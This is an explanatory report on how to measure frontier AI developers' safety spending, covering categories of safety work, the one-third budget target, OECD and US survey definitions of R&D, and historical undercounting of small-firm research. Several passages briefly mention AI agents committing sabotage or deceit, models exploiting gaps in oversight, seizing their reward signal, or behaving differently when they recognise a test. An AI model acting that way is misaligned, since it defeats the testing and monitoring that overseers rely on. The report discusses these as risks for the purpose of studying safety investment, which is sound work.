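# Measuring what frontier AI developers spend on safety, beyond formal research and development

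## Safety work at a frontier developer and why its cost is asked for

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies also pay for work that reduces the harm their models might do, from research on how a model arrives at its answers to the staff who shut down a fraudster's account. Nobody outside the developers knows how much they spend on safety in a year, and there is no agreed way to work it out, because people disagree on which work counts as safety and on what total to compare it with. The question has mattered more since 2023, when *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues) called for at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

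Frontier developers publish very little that would help measure what they spend on safety. Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company's 2026 draft prospectus gave roughly 80 of 261 pages to risks and described its safety efforts as "resource-intensive", but did not disclose what it was spending on safety research. For *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, CBS News asked several AI companies how much of their computing power went to safety research, and none gave a number.

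Outsiders therefore rely on partial evidence. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a rough estimate of staffing to conclude that investment in safety roles looked negligible compared with the money for more powerful systems. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety* uses the companies' published research instead, but its author warns that this measure has only a doubtful connection to what one wants to know.

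Even with fuller disclosure, safety spending would be hard to separate from other spending. Anthropic told investors, according to Wang and Soni, that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive AI talent and safety. But safety work also requires computing power and talent, so much of its cost falls under the other two headings. Anthropic also argues that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, which The Business Times called a paradox in *Safer AI through more powerful models*. A company that followed this reasoning could record much of its ordinary model development as safety spending.

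### Ten kinds of safety work

Any estimate of safety spending has to begin with a list of safety work. The following ten activities cover most of what a developer does to reduce harm from its models.

1. Alignment and interpretability research. Alignment research looks for ways to make a model pursue the goals its developer intended. Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does.
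2. Tests for dangerous capabilities. Staff measure whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, sometimes by comparing people who have the model's help with people who do not.
3. Red-teaming. Testers play the attacker and try to trick a model into giving help that it ought to refuse.
4. Safety training of released models. Developers train a model further, on examples and feedback, so that it declines harmful requests and answers honestly.
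5. Safeguards that run while a model serves users. These include classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block misuse. They consume computing power whenever customers use the model.
6. Monitoring of users and of the developer's own AI agents. Staff and software search for accounts that criminals or hostile states control. They also watch agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for sabotage or deceit inside the company.
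7. Security of model weights. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and a thief who copies them has the model without the developer's controls. Protection takes security engineers, access restrictions and guarded hardware.
8. Incident response. When a model causes harm or a safeguard fails, staff investigate, repair the fault and notify the people and authorities concerned.
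9. Policy, governance and reporting. Staff write the safety framework, a document that sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. They also run whistleblowing channels and prepare the reports that laws and voluntary codes require.
10. Outside testing, bug bounties and grants. Developers give independent testers access to models before release, reward people who report flaws, and fund safety researchers elsewhere.

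Most of these have a counterpart among the 37 indicators of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. Seven reviewers graded nine companies, from a C+ for Anthropic to an F for the French developer Mistral. The reviewers judged practices, some of which can cost almost nothing, such as endorsing a public statement on superintelligence. Another indicator is a trial of what people can do with a model's help, which needs participants and expert supervision. A company could improve its grade considerably on a small budget, so the grades are a poor guide to safety spending.

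Some safety work at a frontier developer, such as alignment, looks like research by any standard. Safeguards, monitoring and incident response are running costs that recur for as long as the product is on the market, and much of that spending would fall outside the official definition of R&D.

Several safety activities also serve a commercial purpose. Safety training makes a model follow instructions better, which customers want, and weight security protects the company's most valuable trade secret as well as the public. Economists call spending that serves two purposes a joint cost, and there is no single correct way to split it. Research has the same problem. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how a developer might divide its computing power, Gan (2026) notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research, the work that makes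 models more powerful, and that legitimate safety research can also advance capabilities.

### Spending, effort and results

Spending is the money the company pays out. Effort is what that money buys, mainly staff time and computing power, which the industry calls compute. The result is the harm prevented. People who ask about spending usually care about the result, but the two are only weakly related.

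Changing prices are one reason that spending is an imperfect measure of how much safety work a developer does. If salaries for AI researchers double, the same budget buys half as many hours of their work. Hardware, by contrast, has become cheaper. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost-effectiveness of AI chips has improved by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, a developer with a flat budget for safety compute could buy almost twice as much after two years, with no change in the dollars spent.

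It is even less certain that effort will produce results. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for one kind of safety effort, human oversight of AI systems that do research. They distinguish a company's capacity for oversight (expertise, staff, monitoring tools) from the oversight it achieves, since a company may have the tools but not use them, whether to save money or through negligence. They then compare the oversight achieved with the amount needed. Faster research by AI systems produces more code and more decisions to check, so a company could double its oversight staff and still fall further behind. They also propose that companies track how researchers spend their hours, but caution that time spent is an imperfect guide to the quality of the output.

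Some of the work may not succeed, however much is spent on it. Bengio and colleagues write that simply using more computing power to train bigger models cannot solve the technical problems of safety, that some of these problems may need breakthroughs, and that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time. Anthropic told prospective investors that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. It also said that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which limits what the company can learn from testing, however much testing it pays for.

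The timing of safety research also matters. In Gan's model, a developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and paying customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later date, so earlier research protects more of the remaining period. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, Gan finds that extra safety compute, taken from customers and weighted towards the early months, lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. These figures follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. In the model, the effect also depends on where the extra compute comes from, so the amount alone is not enough to predict it. If the compute comes from capability research instead of from serving customers, the frontier advances more slowly and safety knowledge has longer to accumulate before each new level of capability,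 but the developer is exposed to the dangers of each level for longer.

Spending can even rise as safety gets worse. A serious incident adds to the bill for investigation and repair, while a decision to wait may reduce risk and barely show up in the accounts. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* in The Indian Express. The main losses from such a delay are the income and the lead over rivals that the company may give up, neither of which is recorded as spending.

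Spending is still a useful measure. A developer that spends almost nothing on the ten activities is unlikely to be doing them well, and money is easier to count than avoided catastrophes. But spending only measures what a company gives up for safety, so judging what it gets in return requires other evidence.

### Numerator and denominator

Developers differ so much in size that most proposals refer to a share instead of an amount. A safety share is safety spending, staff or compute divided by some total. Suppose that a company spends $100 million on safety, and has a research budget of $1 billion and total costs of $10 billion. Its safety share is 10% when measured against the research budget and 1% when measured against total costs. Both figures are correct, so the company's press office could cite the higher one and a critic the lower one.

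Safety's share of a developer's spending depends considerably on which total is used. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses. It also reported revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, which imply operating costs of about $17 billion. A hypothetical $100 million of safety spending in those six months would be 1.1% of computing and infrastructure expenses and 0.6% of operating costs.

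Safety's share of compute also depends on which total it is measured against. Gan's reference case assigns 50% of a developer's compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, so safety receives 5% of all compute but about 9% of research compute (5/55). Anthropic has published two such shares for a single week in July 2026: 6% of its AI R&D compute and 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D, as The Indian Express noted in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

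The numerator needs as much care as the denominator, because counting only research and testing gives a smaller figure than also counting safeguards, monitoring and weight security. The two also have to match in scope, so a broad count of safety work should be divided by a broad spending total, and spending on safety research by total research spending. Safeguards that run for customers, for example, are an operating cost, and dividing them by a research budget produces a ratio that could in principle exceed 100%.

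### The call for one third

The best-known target for safety's share of AI R&D budgets comes from a paper by 25 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI research, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The paper first circulated in 2023, and *Science* published it in May 2024. They argued that companies were spending vast resources on making AI more powerful and far less on making it safe, and they asked large technology companies and public funding bodies to devote a third or more of their AI R&D budgets to correcting this imbalance.

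They were fairly specific about the research they wanted. Five of their nine areas concern the reliability of the systems themselves:

- oversight and honesty, since capable models can exploit gaps in the checks on them;
- robustness, meaning predictable behaviour in new situations;
- interpretability and transparency;
- inclusive development, which covers bias and the values of the populations that AI will affect;
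- emerging challenges, failures so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a system that takes control of its own reward signal.

The remaining four are meant to support regulation or limit the damage when other measures fail: tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a model is inclined to use them, assessment of risk in a social context, and defences against AI-enabled attacks.

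They did not define "AI R&D budget". They did not say whether it includes the computing power for training commercial models, which may be most of the cost, or the engineers who turn a model into a product. They also did not say whether the total already includes existing safety work, whereas Chan and colleagues explicitly count both capabilities research and safety and security research as AI R&D. Whether safety is included makes a large difference to the amount required. If a budget of $1 billion includes safety, a third of it is $333 million. If the $1 billion pays for capabilities alone and safety is added on top, the company must spend $500 million on safety to make it a third of the combined $1.5 billion.

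"Ethical use" has no definition either, and it widens the numerator by an unknown amount. The money could be for the nine research areas alone, or it could also pay for weight security and incident reporting, which Bengio and colleagues discuss in a separate part of the paper as matters for regulation. They describe one-third as comparable to funding for AI capabilities, but if capabilities receive everything else, they get twice as much as safety. Bengio and colleagues do not calculate what the nine areas would cost, and their only measure of existing safety work is an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. That estimate covers research papers across the whole field and cannot serve as a baseline for company budgets.

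As the idea spread, both the resource being counted and the safety work it was meant for changed. BNN Bloomberg's *50 50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) refers to a third of companies' computational resources for safety testing. Hinton doubted that companies would set aside so much voluntarily, but he thought it might be feasible if all of them had to, because the burden would be equally hard on each. He also suggested to CBS News that "like a third" of computing power go to safety research. A company could meet one of these versions and miss another. For example, a developer whose safety teams had many people but used few chips might devote a third of its payroll to safety but far less than a third of its compute.

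Such differences will matter more if a minimum share becomes mandatory. Developers have made voluntary compute pledges since 2023, and Gan cites a more recent proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to set minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. Under a legal minimum, a company would gain by counting borderline work as safety or by leaving costs out of the total. A regulator can tell from outside roughly how much compute a developer has, and a cloud provider can see whether a job is training a model or running one, but Gan observes that it is harder to tell whether the job was safety research.

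## What surveys and company accounts count as research and development

Governments have surveyed companies about their research spending for decades, so official figures are a natural place to look for safety spending. Statistical offices decide what counts as research and development (R&D) using a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. American companies use an accounting standard when they report R&D to investors. The two definitions overlap a good deal, and both suit a laboratory or a factory better than a company that keeps changing its product while customers are using it.

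### The five Frascati criteria

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) defines R&D as creative and systematic work that aims to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of existing knowledge. An activity must meet five criteria, all of them at least in principle:

- Novel. The work aims at new findings. For a company, this means findings that are new to the business and not already in use in its industry, so copying and reverse engineering do not qualify.
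- Creative. The work starts from original ideas or hypotheses. Routine changes to a product fail this criterion, but a new method for a common task can pass it.
- Uncertain in outcome. At the outset, nobody can say precisely what the result will be, what it will cost, or whether the goal is achievable at all.
- Systematic. The company plans the work, budgets for it, and keeps records of the process and the outcome.
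- Transferable or reproducible. The researchers record what they learn so that others can use or repeat it. Those others may all work for the same company, which can keep the results secret. Failed experiments count too.

Alignment research usually meets all five criteria for research and development. A team that tests whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive has an original hypothesis and a budget, does not know whether the method will work, and writes up the result either way. The team does not have to publish that result, so secret safety research also counts.

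The creative criterion may become harder to apply now that developers hand some of their research to AI agents. The OECD considers human input inherent to creativity and concludes that every R&D project needs the contribution of a researcher. A project probably still qualifies if people choose the question and check the results, but the criteria date from 2015 and do not settle whether an alignment experiment that an agent designs and runs by itself counts as R&D.

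R&D comes in three types: basic research, applied research and experimental development. Most disputes about safety work concern experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to produce additional knowledge for new or improved products and processes. It is narrower than product development because it ends once the work no longer meets the five criteria for R&D, even if the launch is still months away.

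### What the definition leaves out

Several of the OECD's exclusions cover work that safety teams do every day. Routine tests are not R&D, even when R&D staff carry them out. Data collection counts only when it is an integral part of R&D, and routine compliance with standards and regulations does not count. After-sales service and troubleshooting are also excluded, because they mostly involve finding faults and making minor modifications. However, if a problem that appears after launch requires further research, that research counts as what the OECD calls "feedback" R&D.

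Under a separate rule for software, a project is R&D only if completing it depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty systematically. The advance can be small, so an upgrade to an existing program may qualify if it adds to the stock of knowledge. Maintenance does not qualify, and routine debugging qualifies only if it takes place before experimental development ends. The OECD counts creating original encryption or security techniques as R&D, but not using standard ones.

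Whether work counts as R&D does not depend on its cost or importance. A developer could spend $50 million protecting its model weights with the best established techniques and none of it would count, while the work of two engineers developing a new technique would.

The novelty criterion also leaves out the spread of good practice. Suppose one developer publishes a design for a classifier that blocks most requests for help with biological weapons, and four competitors copy it. The public may gain more from the four copies than from the original, but only the original is clearly R&D. The competitors' work would count only if adapting the design to their own models raised new technical problems.

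### The United States survey, step by step

The United States used to measure most business R&D with a dedicated questionnaire, the Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD). According to the Census Bureau's BERD page, that survey ended after the 2024 survey year, and the Annual Business Survey (ABS) now collects the same data. Companies sampled for the current edition, "ABS Reference Year 2025", must answer, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026).

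The Census Bureau runs the Annual Business Survey with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal statistical agency. Their draft *Survey Operations Plan for the Annual Business Survey (ABS) Reference Year 2025* (2026) provides for a sample of 222,000 businesses and 8,000 nonprofit organisations, with data collected from May to December 2026. The detailed R&D questions are for companies with at least ten paid employees. Officials find these companies mainly through a federal register that draws on tax returns, and add others from earlier surveys, stock-market filings and the membership lists of research-intensive industries.

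The survey would be unlikely to miss a large AI developer, because account managers contact about 500 of the biggest R&D performers directly. If one of these companies leaves an item blank, analysts fill it in from available company data or by ad hoc methods. Smaller companies get much less of this attention, which is one reason their research is easier to undercount.

Each company files one return for the whole company, including every subsidiary in which it owns more than half. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so its research would be reported together with Alphabet's work on search and self-driving cars.

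One employee, the survey coordinator, gathers the answers from colleagues in research, accounting, human resources and legal affairs. From interviews, the Census Bureau and NCSES learned that some respondents answer the same question about R&D differently from year to year, and that different parts of one organisation may interpret it differently in the same year. Answers to a question about safety would probably vary more, because safety has no official definition, while R&D has had one for more than half a century.

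The Census Bureau's *Question By Question Guidance* for 2024 describes the R&D questions in their last separate edition. Some have changed since, because merging the two surveys required new wording, as The Census Project's *Follow-up Comments Requested on Revising the Annual Business Survey* (2026) reported. In the 2024 version, a company works through its own R&D spending as follows:

1. It enters its worldwide R&D expense, as its accounts define it.
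2. It subtracts costs that do not belong in the survey total, such as R&D that customers or partners paid for.
3. It divides the remainder among its lines of business, for example software publishing.
4. It separates the costs of its domestic operations from those of its foreign ones.
5. It divides the same total among twelve types of cost, including salaries, stock-based pay, materials, depreciation, contract research and other purchased services.
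6. It separates R&D that it performed itself from R&D that others performed for it, and says in which countries and American states its own R&D took place.

None of these steps divides the money by purpose. The salaries of a researcher who studies deception in models and a colleague who makes the models faster go on the same line. If both work in San Francisco on the same product, their salaries are also recorded under the same state and business code. Spending on a central safety team would be even harder to find, because the Census Bureau lets companies spread the cost of a central research group over their lines of business in proportion to sales or R&D staff. The team's budget would then be mixed with other research in each line.

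The merged survey also collects data on "critical and emerging technologies", a federal category that includes AI. Such questions can identify which companies work on AI. But even an exact figure for AI research would combine safety with other work, because a classifier that blocks bioweapon requests and a coding assistant both count as AI. The topic closest to safety in the operations plan is cybersecurity, one of several possible topics for future editions. A question on it might capture part of what developers spend on protecting model weights.

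The OECD's classification of research by field has the same limitation. It groups projects by the knowledge they draw on, the objects they study, their methods and their areas of application. Alignment research would normally fall under computer and information sciences, along with the work that makes models more powerful.

Even if a survey asked about safety spending, the total might not be published. For the larger R&D performers, statisticians have withheld any number in the published tables that would let a reader estimate one company's answer too closely, along with enough neighbouring numbers to keep anyone from working it out. The United States has only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a national total for their safety research could easily be withheld too.

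### From the company accounts to the survey figure

The Census Bureau tells listed companies to copy the R&D expense they report in the survey from their annual reports. That figure follows ASC Topic 730, the American accounting standard on R&D costs. Private companies should follow the same standard or explain why they cannot.

The Census Bureau illustrates the standard with a list of activities that companies would typically exclude. The list uses the language of manufacturing, but much of it has a parallel in safety work:

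- Routine testing during commercial production resembles the repeated checks that a developer runs on a model already in service.
- Troubleshooting after breakdowns in commercial production resembles incident response.
- Routine, continuing efforts to improve an existing product resemble regular updates to a safeguard.
- Adapting an existing capability to one customer's needs resembles adjusting a model's filters for a hospital or a bank.

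The survey figure differs from the accounts because of the subtraction in the second step. Suppose a developer's accounts show R&D expense of $1 billion. This includes $50 million that a partner reimbursed, $30 million for customer support by research engineers, and $70 million for unfinished research projects that came with the purchase of another company. The developer subtracts all three and reports $850 million as its R&D in the survey. It reports the partner's $50 million in another part of the form, for research that others paid for.

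The American rules can also be stricter than the OECD's. Drug companies often run phase 4 trials, which test a medicine after regulators have approved it. The OECD counts these trials as R&D if they lead to a further scientific or technological advance, but the Census Bureau excludes all of them because the product has already proved feasible. If officials treated AI models the same way, a large study of how a released model behaves with real users could count as R&D in the OECD's statistics but not in the American ones.

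### Where compute and security costs go

Compute is one of a frontier developer's largest costs, and how it enters the R&D figure depends on who owns the chips. If the developer rents computing time for research, the Census Bureau puts the bill under "other purchased services". If the developer buys the chips, the purchase is a capital expenditure, and only the depreciation counts as R&D expense, as NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey 2022* (2024) explains. The survey also collected capital spending for R&D separately.

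For example, a developer buys chips for $1 billion, expects them to last five years, and writes off $200 million a year. If research uses 60% of the chips' time, $120 million a year is R&D expense. If safety experiments use 5% of that research time, their share is $6 million. The accounts and the survey would show the $120 million as part of a larger depreciation figure. The developer can calculate the $6 million only if it records what each job on the chips was for.

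The long training run that produces a commercial model is harder to classify. The OECD normally counts the design, construction and testing of a prototype as R&D, which would make the whole run R&D. But for expensive first-of-a-kind projects that also provide an ordinary service, such as the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, it counts only the extra cost that results from their experimental nature. A training run can both test new methods and make the product that the company will sell. The prototype rule fits better when the developer is trying an untested method, and the power-station rule fits better when it is repeating a known method with newer data.

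Safety's share of R&D depends heavily on whether training runs count as R&D. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on safety research and $1 billion on R&D, of which $500 million is one training run. The same safety spending is 6% of R&D with the run included and 12% without it.

The compute that runs safeguards for customers stays outside R&D, because the company is using a finished tool, not trying to learn something new.

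Security costs can count as R&D directly, as overhead, or not at all. A team that invents a new way to protect model weights is doing R&D. Engineers who guard the research computers with standard methods are not, but their pay may still be included as overhead, because the Census Bureau counts administrative and overhead costs that are clearly associated with a company's R&D. In one of the Bureau's examples, a company counts part of the cost of its staff fitness centre. The pay of staff who protect customer data would normally be excluded, and a developer could also leave out the cost of the classifiers that stop people from misusing its models.

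### The ten activities sorted

The table applies these rules to the ten kinds of safety work. "Depends" means an activity can be R&D in one case and an operating cost in another.

| Safety activity | Is it R&D? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | Inside | It seeks new knowledge and its outcome is uncertain |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Depends | New tests qualify; repeat runs may be routine |
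| Red-teaming | Depends | A search for unknown kinds of attack can qualify; a checklist of known attacks does not |
| Safety training of released models | Depends | New training methods qualify; a known method applied to each update does not |
| Safeguards that run while a model serves users | Mostly outside | Building an original classifier can qualify; running it does not |
| Monitoring of users and AI agents | Mostly outside | New detection methods can qualify; daily monitoring does not |
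| Security of model weights | Mostly outside | Original techniques qualify; standard protection enters only as overhead on R&D |
| Incident response | Mostly outside | Repairs are troubleshooting, unless they require new research |
| Policy, governance and reporting | Outside | Most of it is administration or compliance |
| Outside testing, bug bounties and grants | Depends | Contract research qualifies; rewards for finding ordinary faults do not |

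Among safety activities, only alignment and interpretability research clearly counts as research and development. Even an established interpretability tool, if staff apply it to every new model, would eventually become a routine test, which does not count.

The survey has a line for research that others perform under contract, but a developer's grant to an independent safety group may not fit there if the developer receives nothing in return. The group might report the work itself, because the survey has separate questions for nonprofit organisations. The research would then be in the national statistics, but not under the developer that paid for it.

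### Hard cases

Tests for dangerous capabilities are probably the hardest to classify. Suppose a team spends a year building a test of whether a model can help a novice make a virus. The work is R&D because nobody has measured this before, the team does not know whether its tasks capture the right skills, and it documents the method so that colleagues can repeat it. By the tenth run, the team has settled the tasks, scoring and budget, and the work looks like the routine testing that the OECD excludes from R&D.

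The tenth run of a test is on a new model, so its result is unknown, but that alone does not make it R&D. The result of a blood test is also unknown in advance, and the OECD regards the blood tests in an ordinary medical check as care, not research.

A better argument for including the tenth run is that an unreleased model is more like a new drug than like a patient at a check-up, since the test is done to learn about something new. The OECD counts a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug as R&D and, by convention, also counts clinical trials before approval.

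The Census Bureau excludes routine product testing unless it is an integral part of an R&D project, so I would classify a repeated test by how the developer uses the result, not by how many times the test has been run. If the tenth run helps the developer decide how to train the model further, it is part of the project. If the model is complete and the run only supplies a number for the release report, it is closer to the pre-production units that manufacturers build to obtain a technical or legal certificate, which the OECD does not count as R&D. The same test, with the same staff and cost, could therefore be counted or excluded.

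Counting repeat runs of a safety test as R&D can considerably increase the recorded total. If a test costs $2 million to build and $300,000 for each run, the developer has spent $5 million after ten runs. An accountant who counts only the construction and the first run would record $2.3 million as R&D, while one who counts every run would record the full $5 million.

Updates to safeguards are another borderline case. Developers repeatedly retrain classifiers as attackers find new ways around them. The accounting standard excludes routine improvements to existing products, which seems to rule out this work. Under the OECD's rule for software, small advances can count if they add to the stock of knowledge. An update that defeats a new kind of attack could therefore reasonably count as R&D, unlike one that only adds last week's examples to the training data.

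Work on a serious incident may move in and out of R&D within a few weeks. Engineers first close the accounts involved and repair the fault, which is troubleshooting. If they then find that no known defence works against the attack, their search for a new one is feedback R&D. When they install the new defence across the product, the work is operational again. The same people may do all of this work, and unless they record their hours by task, the company has to guess how much of their pay was for R&D.

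### Two errors with different remedies

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on safety in a year. Of this, $60 million meets the definition of R&D, and $40 million goes to running classifiers, monitoring accounts, responding to incidents and complying with regulations. If the developer's R&D totals $1 billion, its survey return includes the $60 million in that total without identifying it as safety spending, and leaves out the $40 million.

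A wider definition of spending would include the $40 million, but it would also include the running costs of everything else the company does, and safety spending would be no easier to pick out. Asking what research and development is for would identify the $60 million but still miss the $40 million, so a developer that relied mainly on safeguards would seem to neglect safety compared with one that did mainly research. Estimating safety spending requires both a wider definition and a way to identify safety spending within it.

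## How research surveys miss small-scale and informal work

Official surveys also miss some work that does meet the definition of R&D. Economists documented this in the 1980s in small manufacturing firms, where staff often did research alongside other duties and nobody recorded it separately. Safety work at AI developers can look similar, because a safety team may be small and people with other jobs may do some of the work. The comparison fits part-time safety work and some small companies well, but it is misleading for safety teams inside large developers.

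### The Dutch comparison

In 1984 the economist Alfred Kleinknecht surveyed about 3,000 Dutch manufacturing firms with at least ten employees, and 1,842 replied. He compared their answers with the official R&D survey of the Dutch Central Bureau of Statistics in a short 1987 note and more fully in *Firm Size and Innovation* (Kleinknecht, 1989).

Both surveys used the same definition of R&D, taken from the Dutch text of the Frascati Manual, which Kleinknecht printed word for word on the back flap of his questionnaire. But the Central Bureau asked how much money a firm had spent on R&D, while Kleinknecht asked whether it had an R&D department. If it had none, he explained that other departments might do R&D too. For example, the sales department might develop a new product, or the production department might improve a process. He then asked for a rough estimate of the person-years involved (one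 person-year is a year of full-time work by one person), which a senior manager could give without searching the company's files.

The table shows how many firms did R&D according to each survey.

| Employees | Official survey, 1981 | Kleinknecht's survey, 1983 | Firms with an R&D department, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | no figure | 544 | 85 |
| 20–49 | no figure | 736 | 144 |
| 50–99 | 155 | 435 | 117 |
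| 100–199 | 158 | 345 | 178 |
| 200–499 | 138 | 248 | 128 |
| 500 or more | 141 | 155 | 107 |

Among firms with 50 to 99 employees, Kleinknecht found 2.8 times as many doing R&D as the official survey did. The ratio was 1.8 for firms with 200 to 499 employees and 1.1 for the largest firms. His estimates are conservative in one respect, because he assumed that firms that did not reply did no R&D, and small firms replied less often than large ones.

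The official survey seems to have counted mainly firms with a formal research department. Among firms with at least 50 employees, 530 had such a department, close to the official count of 592 firms with R&D. Kleinknecht counted 1,183.

The missing firms each did fairly little research. Those with fewer than 50 employees averaged about 1.5 person-years. In the official survey, firms with 500 or more employees did about 90% of private R&D in Dutch manufacturing. Kleinknecht lowered their share to 77.3% after including firms with 10 to 49 employees. If the large firms did the same amount of research in both surveys, the true total was about 16% above the official one (90/77.3). So the official survey missed at least half of the firms with R&D but a much smaller share of the R&D.

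Kleinknecht gave four reasons why his own count might be too high:

- His address list sometimes included several firms that belonged to one holding company, while the Central Bureau let some holding companies file a single return.
- The Ministry of Economic Affairs, which subsidised R&D, paid for the survey, and the minister recommended it in a letter. Some firms may have exaggerated to make a good impression.
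- The Central Bureau sometimes telephoned firms about doubtful answers and rejected the R&D they had reported. Kleinknecht made no such checks.
- His figures were for 1983 and the official ones for 1981, and R&D had grown slightly in between.

He thought these could explain only a small part of the difference. That is plausible for firms with 50 to 99 employees, where his count was almost three times the official one. For the largest firms, the two counts differed by only 14, so there may have been no real gap.

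Kleinknecht returned to the subject in *More evidence on the undercounting of small firm R&D* (Kleinknecht and Reijnen, 1991). *Innovation, Formal vs. Informal R&D, and Firm Size* (Santarelli and Sterlacchini, 1990) reported a similar gap in Italy, where the official R&D survey for 1985 included 1,100 firms, while an innovation survey for the same year found 2,874 that did R&D. Among innovating manufacturers with 20 to 49 employees, 4.4% had an R&D department and another 11.5% did R&D only in other departments.

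### Why small firms' research went missing

One cause was a size cut-off. The Dutch Central Bureau did not usually survey firms with fewer than 50 employees, and Kleinknecht estimated that 1,280 firms with 10 to 49 employees did R&D. Statistical offices have since extended their coverage. In the United States, a 1992 survey redesign brought in more small firms and service companies, according to the National Academies. The Dutch figures have included R&D by companies with fewer than ten employees since 2011, according to a Statistics Netherlands note on its key R&D figures.

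Surveys with lower cut-offs still miss some firms. Baumann and Kritikos (2016), in *The Link between R&D, Innovation and Productivity*, noted that European innovation surveys provide too little information on firms with fewer than ten employees, which make up about 74% of German manufacturers. In their German data, the smallest firms were less likely than larger firms to do R&D, but those that did were more R&D-intensive. The United States surveys such firms separately. NCSES's *Microbusinesses Performed $5.9 Billion of R&D in the United States in 2023* (2026) counted nearly 41,000 R&D employees in businesses with one to nine staff, but excluded any business with less than $50,000 of R&D.

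Surveys also miss small-scale and informal work because of how economists first thought about research. According to *Business R and D* (2011), a paper on R&D measures in New Zealand, when Chris Freeman wrote the first Frascati Manual in the early 1960s, R&D counted as systematic if it took place in organised research facilities. Those laboratories kept separate accounts, so a company could copy its R&D spending from its books, but a firm without a laboratory usually had no such figure.

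Small firms often did their research part-time and in several departments. Studies from the 1980s found R&D without a department or a budget, often outside regular working hours. *R&D in SMEs* (Ortega-Argilés, Vivarelli and Voigt, 2009), a review of later work, adds that small firms often do R&D only for limited periods. If a production engineer spends one day a week for a year on a new coating for metal parts, the firm has done a fifth of a person-year of R&D, but its accounts show only production wages.

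The official questionnaire made this worse by asking how much firms spent on R&D. A firm could answer correctly only if its accounts were detailed enough, and Kleinknecht suspected that many firms that did a little R&D wrote zero to avoid filling in a complicated form. The Italian statisticians also thought that simpler questions explained much of the gap between their two surveys. Sending the official form to more small firms would therefore have solved only part of the problem, since many could not have filled it in properly.

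### How much the undercount matters

Even an undercount that is small overall can distort comparisons. *Under-Reporting of R&D in Small Firms* (Roper, 1999) estimated that official figures understated total R&D by 13.9% in the United Kingdom but only 2.4% in Germany, where small firms organised their research more formally. If both countries had done the same amount of R&D, the official British figure would have been about 12% lower than the German one (86.1/97.6). Roper calculated that the undercount equalled about half of the historical difference in business R&D between the two countries.

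Undercounting can also make small firms look more efficient than they are. If a firm records only one of its two person-years of research, its output per recorded person-year is twice the true figure. Ortega-Argilés and colleagues report that small firms seem to produce more patents and innovations per unit of R&D, and undercounting could explain some of that apparent advantage.

Economists disagreed about whether informal research was worth counting. Santarelli and Sterlacchini argued that it was less significant than the systematic work of large laboratories. In their data, firms with at least 500 employees introduced an average of 6.55 products that were new to Italy or to their industry, compared with 1.24 for firms with 20 to 49 employees. But the larger firms introduced about five times as many products with at least ten times as many employees, which is weak evidence that formal research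 works better.

Kleinknecht accepted that most informal research was development, but he thought it was worth measuring. Of the firms with fewer than 500 employees that reported R&D, 87.6% had also worked on an innovation that year. He defined innovation broadly, so a product had to be new only to the firm.

### The British correction

The best recent evidence comes from Britain, where companies can claim tax relief on R&D. The spending behind these claims had risen substantially above the total in the country's R&D survey. In most countries the survey gives the higher figure, so the difference suggested a fault in the British one. In 2022 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a company-by-company comparison of the survey and the tax records. Companies in both sets of records reported fairly similar amounts, but more than 52,000 businesses that had claimed tax relief in 2019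 were missing from the population that the survey was meant to cover.

The cause was the list ONS sampled from, which contained only known R&D performers. ONS had built the list from questions in its other business surveys, so a small firm that had never received one of those surveys was unlikely to be on it.

To correct its past figures, ONS estimated how many firms on the full business register did R&D and divided that by the number on its list. It calculated this uplift factor separately for each industry and for firms above and below 100 employees, so the factors show how much the gap differed by sector.

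| Product group | Under 100 employees | 100 employees or more |
|---|---|---|
| Technical testing and miscellaneous business activities | 13.6 | 1.1 |
| Software development | 11.7 | 1.3 |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Chemicals | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Research and development services | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The register had almost twelve small software firms with R&D for every one on the list. The list was nearly complete in pharmaceuticals and research services, where research is an obvious part of the business. ONS warned that the individual factors are uncertain because many come from small samples. The factors are also based on numbers of firms, so using them to correct spending effectively assumes that the missing firms spent about as much as listed firms of similar size in the same industry.

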